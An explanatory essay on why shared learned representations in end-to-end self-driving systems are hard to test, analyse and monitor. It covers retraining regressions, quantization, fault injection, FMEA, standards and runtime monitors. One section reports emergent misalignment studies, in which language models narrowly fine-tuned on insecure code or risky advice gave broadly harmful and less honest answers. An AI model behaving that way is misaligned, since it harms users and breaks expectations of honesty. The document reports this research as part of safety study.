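Engineers had met this problem in practice before end-to-end driving became common. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on experience at Google to describe a principle they call CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, retraining may alter how much weight the model gives to all the others. Changing the choice of data, the training settings or almost anything else can also have widespread effects. The principle is a rule of thumb, and many changes have tiny effects.

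Sculley and colleagues also warn that improving one part can damage another. If a signal has always been slightly wrong, the model that uses it has probably learned to compensate, so correcting the signal makes that model worse.

A shared representation can cause problems even when the new features are just as good as the old ones. In the made-up car whose representation has two numbers, a retrained encoder might store the same information in the opposite order, so that (1.0, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 1.0). The old heads would then compute a pedestrian score of 0.70 and a braking signal of 0.45. Both are below their thresholds, so the car would keep driving.

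Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested this with a real network in the CARLA simulator. They trained two encoders of the same design on the same data, starting from different random weights. The two mapped the scene about equally well, but when they connected the second encoder to the driving policy trained with the first, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91.

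The team then inserted a small "stitching" layer to translate the new features into the old ones. The simplest version computes Az + b, with A and b fitted to 2,048 pairs of feature vectors that the two encoders produced for the same moments. A second version uses a small convolution.

| Change to the encoder | No repair | Linear layer | Convolution | Policy retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start | 34.9 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
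| Different sensors | 15.3 | 43.8 | 91.2 | 97.6 |
| Trained on real drives | 34.8 | 35.6 | 89.9 | 35.1 |

In the first row, a linear translation restored almost all of the score, so the information must have been present but arranged differently. For the change of sensors, fitting the convolution took 0.91 hours and retraining took 22.18 hours, although retraining gave a better score. All the scores come from one scenario, a right turn into dense traffic. The experiment also kept the policy fixed and, in the first row, trained the encoder from scratch. A routine update that continues from the old weights, or retrains the heads too, should do less harm.

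### Better on average, worse on some cases

An update can improve a system's average performance and still make it fail on cases it used to handle correctly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case a *negative flip* if the old version got it right and the new version gets it wrong. Their negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips.

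Suppose the old version of a driving network passes 900 of 1,000 test scenes. The new version fixes 70 of the failures but fails 50 scenes that the old version passed, so it passes 900 + 70 − 50 = 920. Accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent, with a negative flip rate of 5 per cent. But 50 of the new version's 80 failures are new. Engineers who had learned to work around the old failures, perhaps by keeping the car off certain roads, would now face mostly unfamiliar ones.

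Flips occur even when the new model is trained on the same data as the old one. Yan and colleagues compared two such ResNet-152 image classifiers, trained from different random starts. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of images, but their answers differed on 10.4 per cent. If each was right in half of those disagreements, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2 per cent of all images.

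Flip rates for language models vary widely. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) found rates from 2.6 to 55.2 per cent in updates within the same model family. They counted flips as a share of the answers that the old version got right, which gives higher figures than dividing by all cases. The highest rate came from an update of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. The new version was 1.8 percentage points more accurate on a set of mathematics problems but failed on 248 of the 449 that the old version had solved. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that flips were more common in updates with smaller average improvements.

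### Driving planners after seven updates

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, counted flips for two driving planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They sorted recorded drives from the nuPlan dataset into seven groups by scenario type, trained each planner on one group after another, and compared the result with the original planner in closed-loop simulation. In some runs they trained every weight. In others they kept the original weights fixed and trained only *adapters*, which are small added layers. *Replay* mixes stored examples from earlier groups into the new training data.

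| Planner and training | Passed before | Lost | Gained | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights | 32 of 56 | 19 | 4 | 17 |
| PlanTF, adapters | 32 of 56 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| PlanTF, adapters and replay | 32 of 56 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Diffusion Planner, all weights | 48 of 56 | 14 | 3 | 37 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 48 of 56 | 28 | 2 | 22 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters and replay | 48 of 56 | 1 | 2 | 49 |

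The adapters made up only 0.61 per cent of Diffusion Planner's parameters, yet training them broke twice as many scenarios as training the whole model. The number of parameters an update changes is evidently a poor measure of how much it changes behaviour. Reversing the order of the groups raised the final driving score after adapter training from 0.318 to 0.776, compared with 0.823 for the original planner.

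Open-loop tests would have missed much of this. In half of the 12 main PlanTF runs, the final planner had a lower path error than the original, but its closed-loop score was worse in all 12. This drop in score can't be due only to later training overwriting earlier lessons, because on average it was already present right after PlanTF finished training on each group.

Fifty-six scenarios is a small sample, but every final version the team tested on a larger panel of 720 also scored below the original. The planners take lists of objects as input, so the experiment shows interference within a planner but can't show what happens to a camera encoder. Joint training on all seven groups recovered much of the loss, though it didn't beat the original planners, so companies that retrain on all their data at once may lose less.

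### The price of fewer flips

Replay worked well for Diffusion Planner and required about 19 per cent more training examples. Another approach, which Yan and colleagues call *focal distillation*, penalises the new network for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right. For each case x it adds a term proportional to

(1 + 5c) × distance(new output, old output)

where c is 1 if the old network was right and 0 otherwise. A departure therefore costs six times as much on a case that the old network had got right. For two ResNet-18 classifiers, this cut the flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and raised the new network's error only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Averaging 16 networks in each version did even better, at 1.70 per cent, but needed 187 million parameters instead of 12 million.

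Such methods help less when the network also has to learn something new. When Yan and colleagues increased the number of image categories from 500 to 1,000, focal distillation reduced flips only from 8.05 to 7.07 per cent. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) cut flips from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent on a similar task, with almost no change in overall error. Their method requires training a second complete network first, as a reference.

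Averaging the old and new weights may be the option that needs the least compute. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, report that this reduces flips without losing the new version's gain in accuracy, and the averaged network takes no more compute to run. Averaging should work best when the new network started from the old one. If two encoders store the same features in different places, averaging them could ruin those features.

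A developer could also keep the old version and use it for risky cases. Sheng and Lu tried this with language models, sending the old model the 10 per cent of requests that looked most likely to flip. This also brought back some of the old model's mistakes, so accuracy in three examples changed by +1.8, 0 and −0.3 percentage points. In a car, this approach would mean storing two networks and often running both.

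### Regressions in cars on the road

Li, Mao and colleagues could attribute each lost scenario to training because they held the rest of the system fixed. A driver who notices that a car brakes later after an update can't tell whether retraining caused the change. The release may contain new weights, planning code and sensor settings, and the traffic may have been different that day.

To show that retraining was responsible, investigators would have to run the same recorded scene through both versions and then swap one change at a time. Without such a test, complaints or a recall can show that a car's behaviour got worse, but not that its shared features were the cause. The two driving experiments above don't provide this evidence, because both used simulated updates instead of releases to a fleet.

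### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on code with security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later studies produced the same effect by fine-tuning models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

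Retraining one ability can have large effects on others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and its honesty score fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

Part of the explanation seems to be that narrow training moves internal features that many answers share. One follow-up produced the effect with a single *rank-1 adapter*, which changes a weight matrix W to

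W + b aᵀ

For any input x, a rank-one update to a layer's weights adds b(a · x) to the layer's output. The size of the change depends on the input, but the change is always along b. Training the update on financial advice can therefore shift answers on any other topic where a · x isn't zero.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured how fine-tuning shifted a model's activations. The shifts on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts overlapped moderately or highly. This overlap is a correlation, but in the Llama experiment they also intervened by taking a direction associated with honesty from the original model and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations. The misaligned rate fell from 40.7 per cent to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent, depending on the method, so about half of the misaligned answers remained. Honesty rose to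 at least 74.6 per cent, well above the original model's score, so the intervention probably did more than reverse the effect of fine-tuning.

The mathematics of shared weights also applies to vehicles and robots, including those that run vision-language-action models. It is much less clear whether the broad change in character would occur in them too. A language model is trained on a great deal of reckless and malicious text, and narrow training may strengthen a general pattern already learned from it. A driving network might have a comparable pattern for assertive driving. If so, training it to merge more boldly could also make it yield less to pedestrians, though none of these studies tested that.

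### Rounding the weights to fit the car's computer

Even a network that nobody retrains may change before it reaches the car. Engineers often convert its numbers to a smaller format, such as the 8-bit integers in the bit-flip example, and this *quantization* rounds them. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) gives the usual formula:

q = clip(round(x/s) + z_p, q_min, q_max)

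Here x is the original number, s is the step between neighbouring values, z_p is an offset, and q is the stored integer. With s = 0.004, as in that example, and no offset, a weight of 0.0413 becomes 0.040. The error is at most half a step, far less than a flipped sign bit can cause. But rounding changes almost every weight, so it affects every head.

Small errors, if independent, add up to a typical total of about 0.04 in a neuron with 1,000 inputs of size one. Storing the same range in 4 bits instead of 8 makes the steps 16 times as wide and raises the total to about 0.6. The clip function can also damage activations. The paper sets their range from 256 simulated frames of typical driving, so an unusual scene could produce values outside that range, which the function would cut off.

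*Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control* (2025) tested 4-bit rounding on CILRS, a simulated driving network. In the town and weather the network had trained in, rounding cut its success rate from 82 to 34 per cent. Training it with the rounding in place raised the rate to 62 per cent, and the paper's own version of that training raised it to 80. This training is another update, so it may cause flips of its own. Milder rounding may do little harm. In a small pilot with text classifiers, *Alteron* (2026) flagged only one regression after quantization.

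The average error in the features is a poor predictor of task success, as the sensitivity rule predicts. *Quantization for Action, Execution for Deployment* (2026) tested a robot planner that ranks possible actions by their predicted consequences. Four altered versions had almost the same feature error, between 0.0219 and 0.0231, but their success rates ranged from 79.9 to 90.3 per cent. When two actions have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can reverse their order and change which one the robot takes. *Predict Before You Deploy* (2026) instead compares the actions that the original and rounded networks output for the same recorded observations, to estimate how much the rounding will reduce task success.

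## Why the failures are hard to list in advance

Testing and safety analysis both start from a list of things that can go wrong. For a modular pipeline, much of that list comes from the format of the data passed between modules. If the format has a field for position, for example, the position can be wrong. A shared representation also has fields, but they are numbered, and most have no agreed meaning.

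### Errors a tester can type in

A tester of a modular pipeline can edit the object list directly, for example by deleting a pedestrian, moving a car half a metre or adding a car that isn't there. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) automated the search for edits that are both realistic and harmful. They trained a network to imitate an existing object detector's mistakes. Given the true positions of everything in a nuScenes scene, the network outputs boxes with the misses, false alarms and wrong velocities typical of that detector. Thirty-two numbers per object control which mistakes appear. They then adjusted these numbers step by step to bring the self-driving car's planned path closer to another object, keeping each number within three standard deviations of its usual value.

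| Detector imitated | Collisions, typical errors | Collisions, chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 6.28% |

The percentages are the share of scenes in which the planned path hits something within three seconds. For BEVFormer, the chosen errors raised this share by 85 per cent. In the comparison with DETR3D, the errors that caused collisions were about the same size as the detector's real errors or smaller, so the harm probably came from which objects were wrong and in what combination. The most common effects were sudden braking and unwarranted acceleration. These are open-loop results for a simple planner, but engineers can use them because each harmful error has a known type, size and object.

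Hanselmann and colleagues suggest extending the method to learned features in future work. One obstacle is that nobody can write down the correct value of a learned feature to compare with, the way a person can draw the correct box around a car. A tester could run the same frame through the encoder with and without artificial snow and subtract one result from the other. That would produce realistic errors in the features, but only for disturbances the tester had already thought of.

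### Too many combinations

Suppose the representation has 1,024 features. Testing them one at a time takes 1,024 tests per frame, which is manageable. The number of pairs is

1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776

and there are about 178 million triples. At 20 tests a second, running every pair on just 1,000 frames would take 303 days, with only one size and direction of error for each feature.

Pairs of errors matter because two harmless errors can add up to a harmful one. In the made-up car with two-number features, the pedestrian score was 1.10 and the threshold was 0.8. Two errors that each lower the score by 0.2 would pass separate tests, but together they would lower it to 0.7 and make the car miss the pedestrian. The effects of small errors add, so the sensitivity rule can predict their combined effect without a separate test, but testers would still have to recompute the sensitivities for every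 new frame.

Testers often deal with an unmanageable number of cases by sampling at random, which works badly if the harmful cases are very rare. A network with 7 billion 8-bit weights has 5.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. Suppose that 100 of them are critical, meaning that flipping any one of them causes a failure. The chance that 300 random flips include at least one is about

300 × 100 / (5.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

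or one in two million. For an even chance of finding one, a tester would need about 390 million flips. The robot networks that survived hundreds of random flips but failed after a few chosen ones are consistent with this arithmetic. For faults that strike at random, such as those from cosmic radiation, the low number is good news. It gives no comfort about attackers or about retraining, since neither changes the weights at random.

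A search guided by a model of the system can do much better than random injection. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* reports 5,000 random injections into modular driving systems over several weeks, none of which caused a safety hazard. The team also listed 98,400 possible faults in the outputs of software modules, but trying them all in simulation would have taken 615 days. Instead, the team built a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each affects the next. For each fault, the network predicted whether the car's stopping distance would exceed the free distance ahead. In under four hours it picked out 561 faults, 460 of which caused hazards when the team injected them.

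Those 460 faults were dangerous in only 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one example, another car cut in on a motorway and reduced the safety margin from 20 metres to 2, and a fault then raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6. The same fault on an empty road might have done nothing, so a complete list would need to pair each fault with the scenes where it is dangerous.

The links in the Bayesian network came from the system's architecture, which has named variables for tracked objects, planned commands and vehicle motion. An end-to-end network has named variables at its input and output, but often few in between. Gradient-based searches, like those that found the critical bits in robot networks, work without named variables but require a goal, such as making the arm miss. They find some of the worst faults for that goal, but don't show how many others exist.

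### What a clean test record proves

If n independent trials produce no failures, a simple calculation limits how high the failure probability p can plausibly be. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For the 5,000 random injections, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability that an injection causes a hazard is 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent. If the probability were any higher, the chance of seeing no hazards in all 5,000 would have been less than 5 per cent. The 460 hazards are consistent with this bound, because random injection would almost never have produced them.

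The same rule applies to driving if each mile counts as a trial. A million miles without a crash gives an upper bound of three crashes per million miles. To show that a car meets a target of at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles (an illustrative figure), it would have to drive 300 million miles without one. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years. Waymo reports more than 200 million autonomous miles in the title of its article on lessons from them. If a kind of failure had never occurred in 200 million miles, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles.

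### Equal scores, different failures

Even a thorough list of one network's failures may not describe the next network trained in the same way. For example, the car ahead might show its brake lights (x₁ = 1) in the training data exactly when the gap is shrinking (x₂ = 1). A network that brakes according to ax₁ + bx₂ fits this data perfectly whenever a + b = 1. One training run might produce a = 1 and b = 0, and another the reverse. The two networks get identical scores on any test data with the same pattern. But when the gap to a car with broken brake lights is shrinking, only the second network brakes.

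D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on standard test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

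D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between networks' standard scores and how well they did on damaged images. The spread in accuracy between seeds also varied a lot with the type of damage. For changed brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so classifiers trained from two different seeds would probably have similar accuracy in bright sunlight.

Starting from a shared pre-trained network reduced some of this variation but didn't remove it. The team fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model from the same starting weights. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on normal images, 0.8 on pixelated ones and 1.9 on images with altered contrast. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed only in how fine-tuning began. Two of them had nearly the same relation between confidence and accuracy on four camera types used in training but differed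 markedly on a fifth that wasn't. A carmaker that changes camera supplier could face the same problem.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that two networks with equal performance may have completely different weaknesses. They also doubt that better specifications could solve the problem. Engineers can specify that the car must handle rain, traffic lights and pedestrians, but they can't list every possible combination of pixels, because the number is practically unlimited.

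Driving models with similar scores on recordings can drive very differently. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models that predicted the recorded steering about equally well. In the CARLA simulator, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most trials. The two models used different training losses and numbers of cameras, so this isn't a pure case of underspecification. But choosing the model with the lowest squared steering error would have identified the best driver in only 6 of 12 comparisons.

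Using more towns and longer routes, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker correlation between performance on recorded driving and closed-loop performance. One reason is that most recorded driving is uneventful. Another is that, as in the snow tests, a plan's distance from the recorded path doesn't show whether it would lead to a collision. Weighting errors more heavily where the model was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13 per cent.

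### Filling in one row and one tree

Safety engineers don't rely on testing alone. They also work out on paper how a system could fail, and FMEA is one of their main methods. Here is one row for a front camera, with made-up scores:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | No image | Car can't see ahead | 9 | 3 | 1 | 27 |

S is the severity of the effect, O is how often the failure occurs, and D is how hard it is to detect. Each is rated from 1 to 10, and the risk score is their product. A missing image is dangerous but easy to notice, so this row has a low score.

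The same table is hard to fill in for a shared encoder. "Wrong features" is an accurate failure mode, but it doesn't determine the effect. In the made-up car, one error led to a missed pedestrian, while another of the same size did no harm. UniAD has five main outputs (tracks, map, predicted motion, occupancy and path). If each can be right or wrong, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways for at least one to be wrong, even ignoring the size of each error. The occurrence column is just as hard to fill in, because learned features don't have long-run failure statistics as camera cables do.

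Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, their account of a 2024 expert seminar, that engineers don't yet have a fault model of learned networks that is good enough to support convincing tests. A fault model is a tested theory of how a part goes wrong, and therefore of what to check. Engineers have such models for conventional hardware and software.

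A fault tree works in the opposite direction, starting from the accident. For a modular car with a separate emergency brake, a small part of one might look like this:

```
Car hits a pedestrian
└── AND
    ├── Planned path crosses the pedestrian
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Detector misses the pedestrian  (0.001)
    │       └── Predictor expects them to stop  (0.002)
    └── Emergency brake doesn't respond         (0.01)
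```

The numbers are made-up probabilities for one encounter. At an OR, small probabilities approximately add, so the planned path is wrong with probability 0.003. At an AND, independent probabilities multiply, so the probability of a collision is 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.00003.

Both methods can miss faults that spread through shared features. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which applies them to training data, notes that a fault tree needs hazards defined in advance and that FMEA may miss interactions between failures. A fault tree can show such interactions, but only those its author has drawn. If the emergency brake read the same BEV grid as the detector, one encoder error could trigger both branches of the AND gate, and multiplying their probabilities would give a result far too low.

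### When 5 per cent of failures are shared

Suppose a car has two channels, and it is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. Each fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ per hour. If they fail independently, both fail with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now let a share β of each channel's failures come from a common cause that disables both. The probability becomes

βp + ((1 − β)p)² 

With β = 0.05, the shared part is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the independent part is about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, 500 times the figure for independent channels. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day would have a joint failure every 20 days on average, instead of every 27 years.

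With β fixed at 0.05, making each channel ten times more reliable would cut the joint failure rate only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels failed independently. Shared failures contribute more to the joint rate than independent ones unless β falls to about 0.0001, meaning that about one failure in 10,000 is shared.

The 5 per cent figure is an assumption, and the true share could be much higher or lower for two heads that read the same encoder. The adversarial experiments on multi-task networks didn't measure how often natural faults disable both outputs, so they can't be used to estimate it. Separate networks may also share failures if developers train them on the same data. The seminar participants didn't resolve how to identify common causes of failure in redundant learned systems, and Troubitsyna and colleagues warn against claiming that two channels are diverse without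 showing that they differ enough.

### Opening the closed box

How far can engineers adapt the classical methods? Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), in *HySAFE-AI*, tried this for an end-to-end driving system. The five authors work at Nvidia, which sells computers and software for self-driving cars. They make three objections to FMEA and fault trees as engineers normally use them:

- The methods describe parts that either work or fail, but a learned representation can be slightly wrong in countless ways.
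- The methods assume that engineers can trace an effect back to its cause, but in a network millions of parameters interact.
- The methods assume stable behaviour, but a network's behaviour depends on the scene and on what came before.

The objection about tracing, that clear causal chains don't exist in such networks, is too strong as stated. An engineer can replace one internal vector with its correct value, rerun the network and see whether the output recovers. If it does, the engineer has found a cause inside the network, but it may not be one that a person can describe or fix. The objection about continuous errors also applies to pressure sensors, which can drift slightly. Engineers handle that drift by setting a limit in units they understand, such as pascals. But nobody knows where to set such a limit for a direction in a BEV grid, and it might have to change from scene to scene.

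*HySAFE-AI* keeps both methods but applies them to smaller parts of the network. A conventional fault tree would show the whole network as one "closed-box" node. *HySAFE-AI* divides it into blocks, including an encoder, a *latent denoiser* that cleans up noisy internal features over several steps, an attention layer that links moments in time, and a trajectory planner. The new tree has separate paths for errors in the internal features and for wrong predictions of motion. Dividing the network this way requires access to its design, which a carmaker buying a finished network might not get.

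Pitale and colleagues also match known failures of AI models to standard FMEA terms. "Hallucination" becomes an incorrect value, for instance, and appears in driving as a pedestrian who isn't there. Some of their rows are:

| Part | Failure | S | O | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser with rounded activations | Phantom pedestrians or obstacles | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 |
| Attention over time | Wrong motion predicted in bad weather | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 |
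| Training data | New road users missing, such as e-scooters | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 |
| Trajectory planner | Physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 |

Two rows share the top score of 252 (9 × 7 × 4). The scores are expert judgements, and small disagreements could change the order. If another expert gave phantom pedestrians a 6 for occurrence, that row would fall to 216 and tie with outdated training data. Multiplying the scores also ranks an impossible manoeuvre well below the other failures, even though it is the most severe in the table.

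The paper then adds safety components and other measures, and the top score falls from 252 to 63. The whole drop comes from lowering the detection score from 4 to 1, again by judgement and without a test. Every other improvement in the table also comes from the detection score, even where this makes little sense. For example, training a network with rounding in place should make rounding failures rarer, not easier to detect.

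The finer analysis is still useful for deciding where to add checks. It wouldn't produce a complete list, and Pitale and colleagues call their examples partial. Their rows also describe one block at a time. If the encoder fails, several later blocks may fail together, and separate scores won't show the combined risk.

### What the standards require

The four International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents most relevant to road vehicles are ISO 26262 (2018), ISO 21448 (2022), ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) and ISO/TS 5083 (2025). These are the editions that *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites.

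ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Developers identify hazards, rate their risk and set safety goals. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which argues for its own monitor, explains that a safety mechanism must then detect enough of the relevant failures and bring the car to a safe state. The share of failures that a mechanism detects is its *diagnostic coverage*. If a sensor has 100 expected failures per billion hours and a check catches 99 of them, the coverage is 99 per cent. Engineers can't calculate that percentage for a fault in a neural network's features without a list of the network's failures and their rates. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) compares standards and marks none of five limitations of neural networks, including poor generalisation and poor robustness, as covered by ISO 26262.

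ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate its chain of causes with a type of stop sign the network hasn't seen. The sign is the *triggering condition*. It activates a weakness in the network, which causes a wrong output that may lead to dangerous behaviour. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the error is harmless. Clause 11 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks. The standard therefore doesn't require a complete list before release. But according to Troubitsyna and colleagues, it gives no guidance on how much remaining risk is acceptable.

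ISO/PAS 8800, which is specific to AI in road vehicles, requires safety analysis in every phase of development. Pitale and colleagues describe its guidance on existing methods as informative, meaning it isn't binding. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that the analysis should find faults and AI errors that could violate the safety requirements, and that its results should inform new requirements for data, design and tests. Developers must also manage datasets from requirements to maintenance and look for gaps that could affect safety.

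ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of whole automated driving systems. Pitale and colleagues find that its advice on AI largely agrees with ISO/PAS 8800, and that the current standards lack specific provisions for large pre-trained models.

The same wrong feature can fall under different safety standards depending on its cause. A flipped bit in an encoder weight is a hardware fault, so ISO 26262 covers it. ISO 21448 applies if the cause is snow, and ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest fit if the cause is a gap in the retraining data. A company that assigns each standard to a different team could end up with three analyses of the encoder but no estimate of its overall failure rate.

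### Could the crash rate be enough?

One reply is that nobody needs the list. Passengers and pedestrians care whether the car crashes, and a crash rate measured over enough miles includes the effects of every internal failure in proportion to how often it occurs. Licensing authorities don't require a similar list for learner drivers. Some experts at the seminar expected that, for the foreseeable future, experiments would do more to establish trust in learned systems than rigorous training and testing procedures.

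Companies already use a version of this argument. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe an approach they call *bootstrapping*. A company drives a certain distance with a safety driver and no crashes, uses that record to estimate the risk, and then extends the record by driving without the safety driver. The participants disagreed about whether removing the safety driver at that stage was responsible, since it makes public roads part of the test.

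The reply is strongest for frequent failures when the software and surroundings stay the same, and it weakens quickly outside those conditions. The fleet that drives 50 million miles a year needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If the company releases five versions a year, each version gets about 10 million miles, which even with no fatal crashes leaves an upper bound of 30 per 100 million miles. Adding up miles from different versions assumes that the versions are equally safe, but retraining can make the system fail in scenes that the old version handled. A developer who updates only the planner in modular software can reuse much of the evidence about the detector, whereas joint retraining may change both.

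An average over all miles can also hide a dangerous condition. If 1 per cent of the 300 million miles were driven in snow, that is only 3 million miles. With no fatal crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate in snow is one per million miles, 100 times higher than the bound for all driving.

The rule of 3/n also assumes independent trials. A faulty update reaches every car at once, and a new type of road sign could confuse a whole fleet in the same week. A long record from before either change is weak evidence of the risk after it. Even under ideal conditions, one crash raises the upper bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n and the distance needed from 300 million to about 474 million miles. Troubitsyna and colleagues point out that a manufacturer might then argue that the crash was a freak event or that the next version has fixed the fault. Accepting the second argument would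 mean that miles driven before the fix no longer describe the car on the road.

They report a proposal that combines the statistics with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The safety case supplies an initial estimate of the crash rate, and the miles then update it. One simple form shows how much this could save. If the initial estimate is an exponential distribution with an average of one fatal crash in b miles, then n miles without one give a 95 per cent upper bound of

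3/(b + n)

With b = 200 million, the fleet needs only 100 million clean miles to reach the target, which takes two years instead of six. But the company can't justify the 200 million with miles it hasn't driven. It would need evidence about how the network fails and how often those failures coincide, so measuring the crash rate doesn't remove the need to examine the network's internals.

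## Noticing a failing representation in operation

Engineers can't list every way a shared representation might fail, so they also need to detect failures while the car is driving. A runtime monitor computes a score for each frame and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The faults it misses depend on the threshold and the data used to compute the score.

### What a monitor can read

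The simplest monitor checks the camera image before it enters the encoder. It might measure contrast and sharpness, or use a small separate network that recognises fog, glare and dirt on the lens. Sahu and colleagues blurred camera frames in CARLA and also proposed a detector for disturbed images. Such a monitor still works if the encoder has failed, but it doesn't measure how much a bad image harms the driving network. Severe fog hardly changed UniAD's collision rate and more than tripled ST-P3's, so the same fog alarm would be mostly false in a car running UniAD but useful in one running ST-P3.

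A monitor can also compare the outputs of several networks. Suppose three of them plan to be 0.1, 0.2 and 1.8 metres left of the lane centre in two seconds. At least one has probably represented the scene wrongly, although two different paths can both be safe. Running three networks takes about three times as much computation, and an alarm for every disagreement would go off often even on good images. Yan and colleagues compared two equally accurate classifiers, which gave different answers on 10.4 per cent of ordinary images. Networks trained on the same data may also give the same wrong answer. Several planning heads on one encoder would need less computation, but an encoder error would reach all of them.

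If the network has auxiliary outputs, a monitor can check its outputs for contradictions, such as an occupied grid cell with no detected object in it or a planned path that runs through a detected van. A contradiction is good evidence of an error, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the outputs are correct, because one encoder error can remove the van from both the detections and the occupancy map.

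Finally, a monitor can compare each frame with earlier ones to catch implausible changes, such as an object vanishing from the middle of a road or a person turning into a vehicle and back. In the Uber crash, a check for unstable labels could have raised an alarm seconds before the software detected an emergency. This kind of check misses constant errors, such as a flipped weight that removes the same pedestrian from every frame, because the outputs stay consistent.

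### Measuring how unusual the features are

The remaining option is to read the shared representation itself and ask how far it lies from the representations of ordinary frames. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the average representation over a set of ordinary frames. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features tend to rise and fall together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average.

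Take the made-up car whose representation has two numbers, and suppose that ordinary frames average (1.0, 0.5). Each number has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If a frame differs from the average by a in the first number and b in the second, the formula becomes

D² = 69.4 × (a² + b² − 1.6ab)

D is 1.6 if both numbers are 0.3 too high, and 4.7 if the first is 0.3 too high and the second is 0.3 too low. The representation has moved equally far in both cases, but D is larger in the second because the two numbers usually rise together and here they moved in opposite directions.

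The earlier example had a pedestrian ahead and z = (1.0, 0.5), so its four errors have these distances:

| Error in z | Consequence | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ lower by 0.25 | car detects the pedestrian but doesn't brake | 2.1 |
| z₁ lower by 0.4 | car misses the pedestrian and doesn't brake | 3.3 |
| z₂ lower by 0.4 | no decision changes | 3.3 |
| z₁ lower by 0.2, z₂ higher by 0.5 | no decision changes | 5.6 |

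The distance is a poor guide to danger here, since the most unusual representation is harmless and the least unusual one cancels the braking. The formula includes the statistics of the features but not the heads' sensitivities, so it measures how unusual a frame is, not how much harm will result.

### Where to set the alarm

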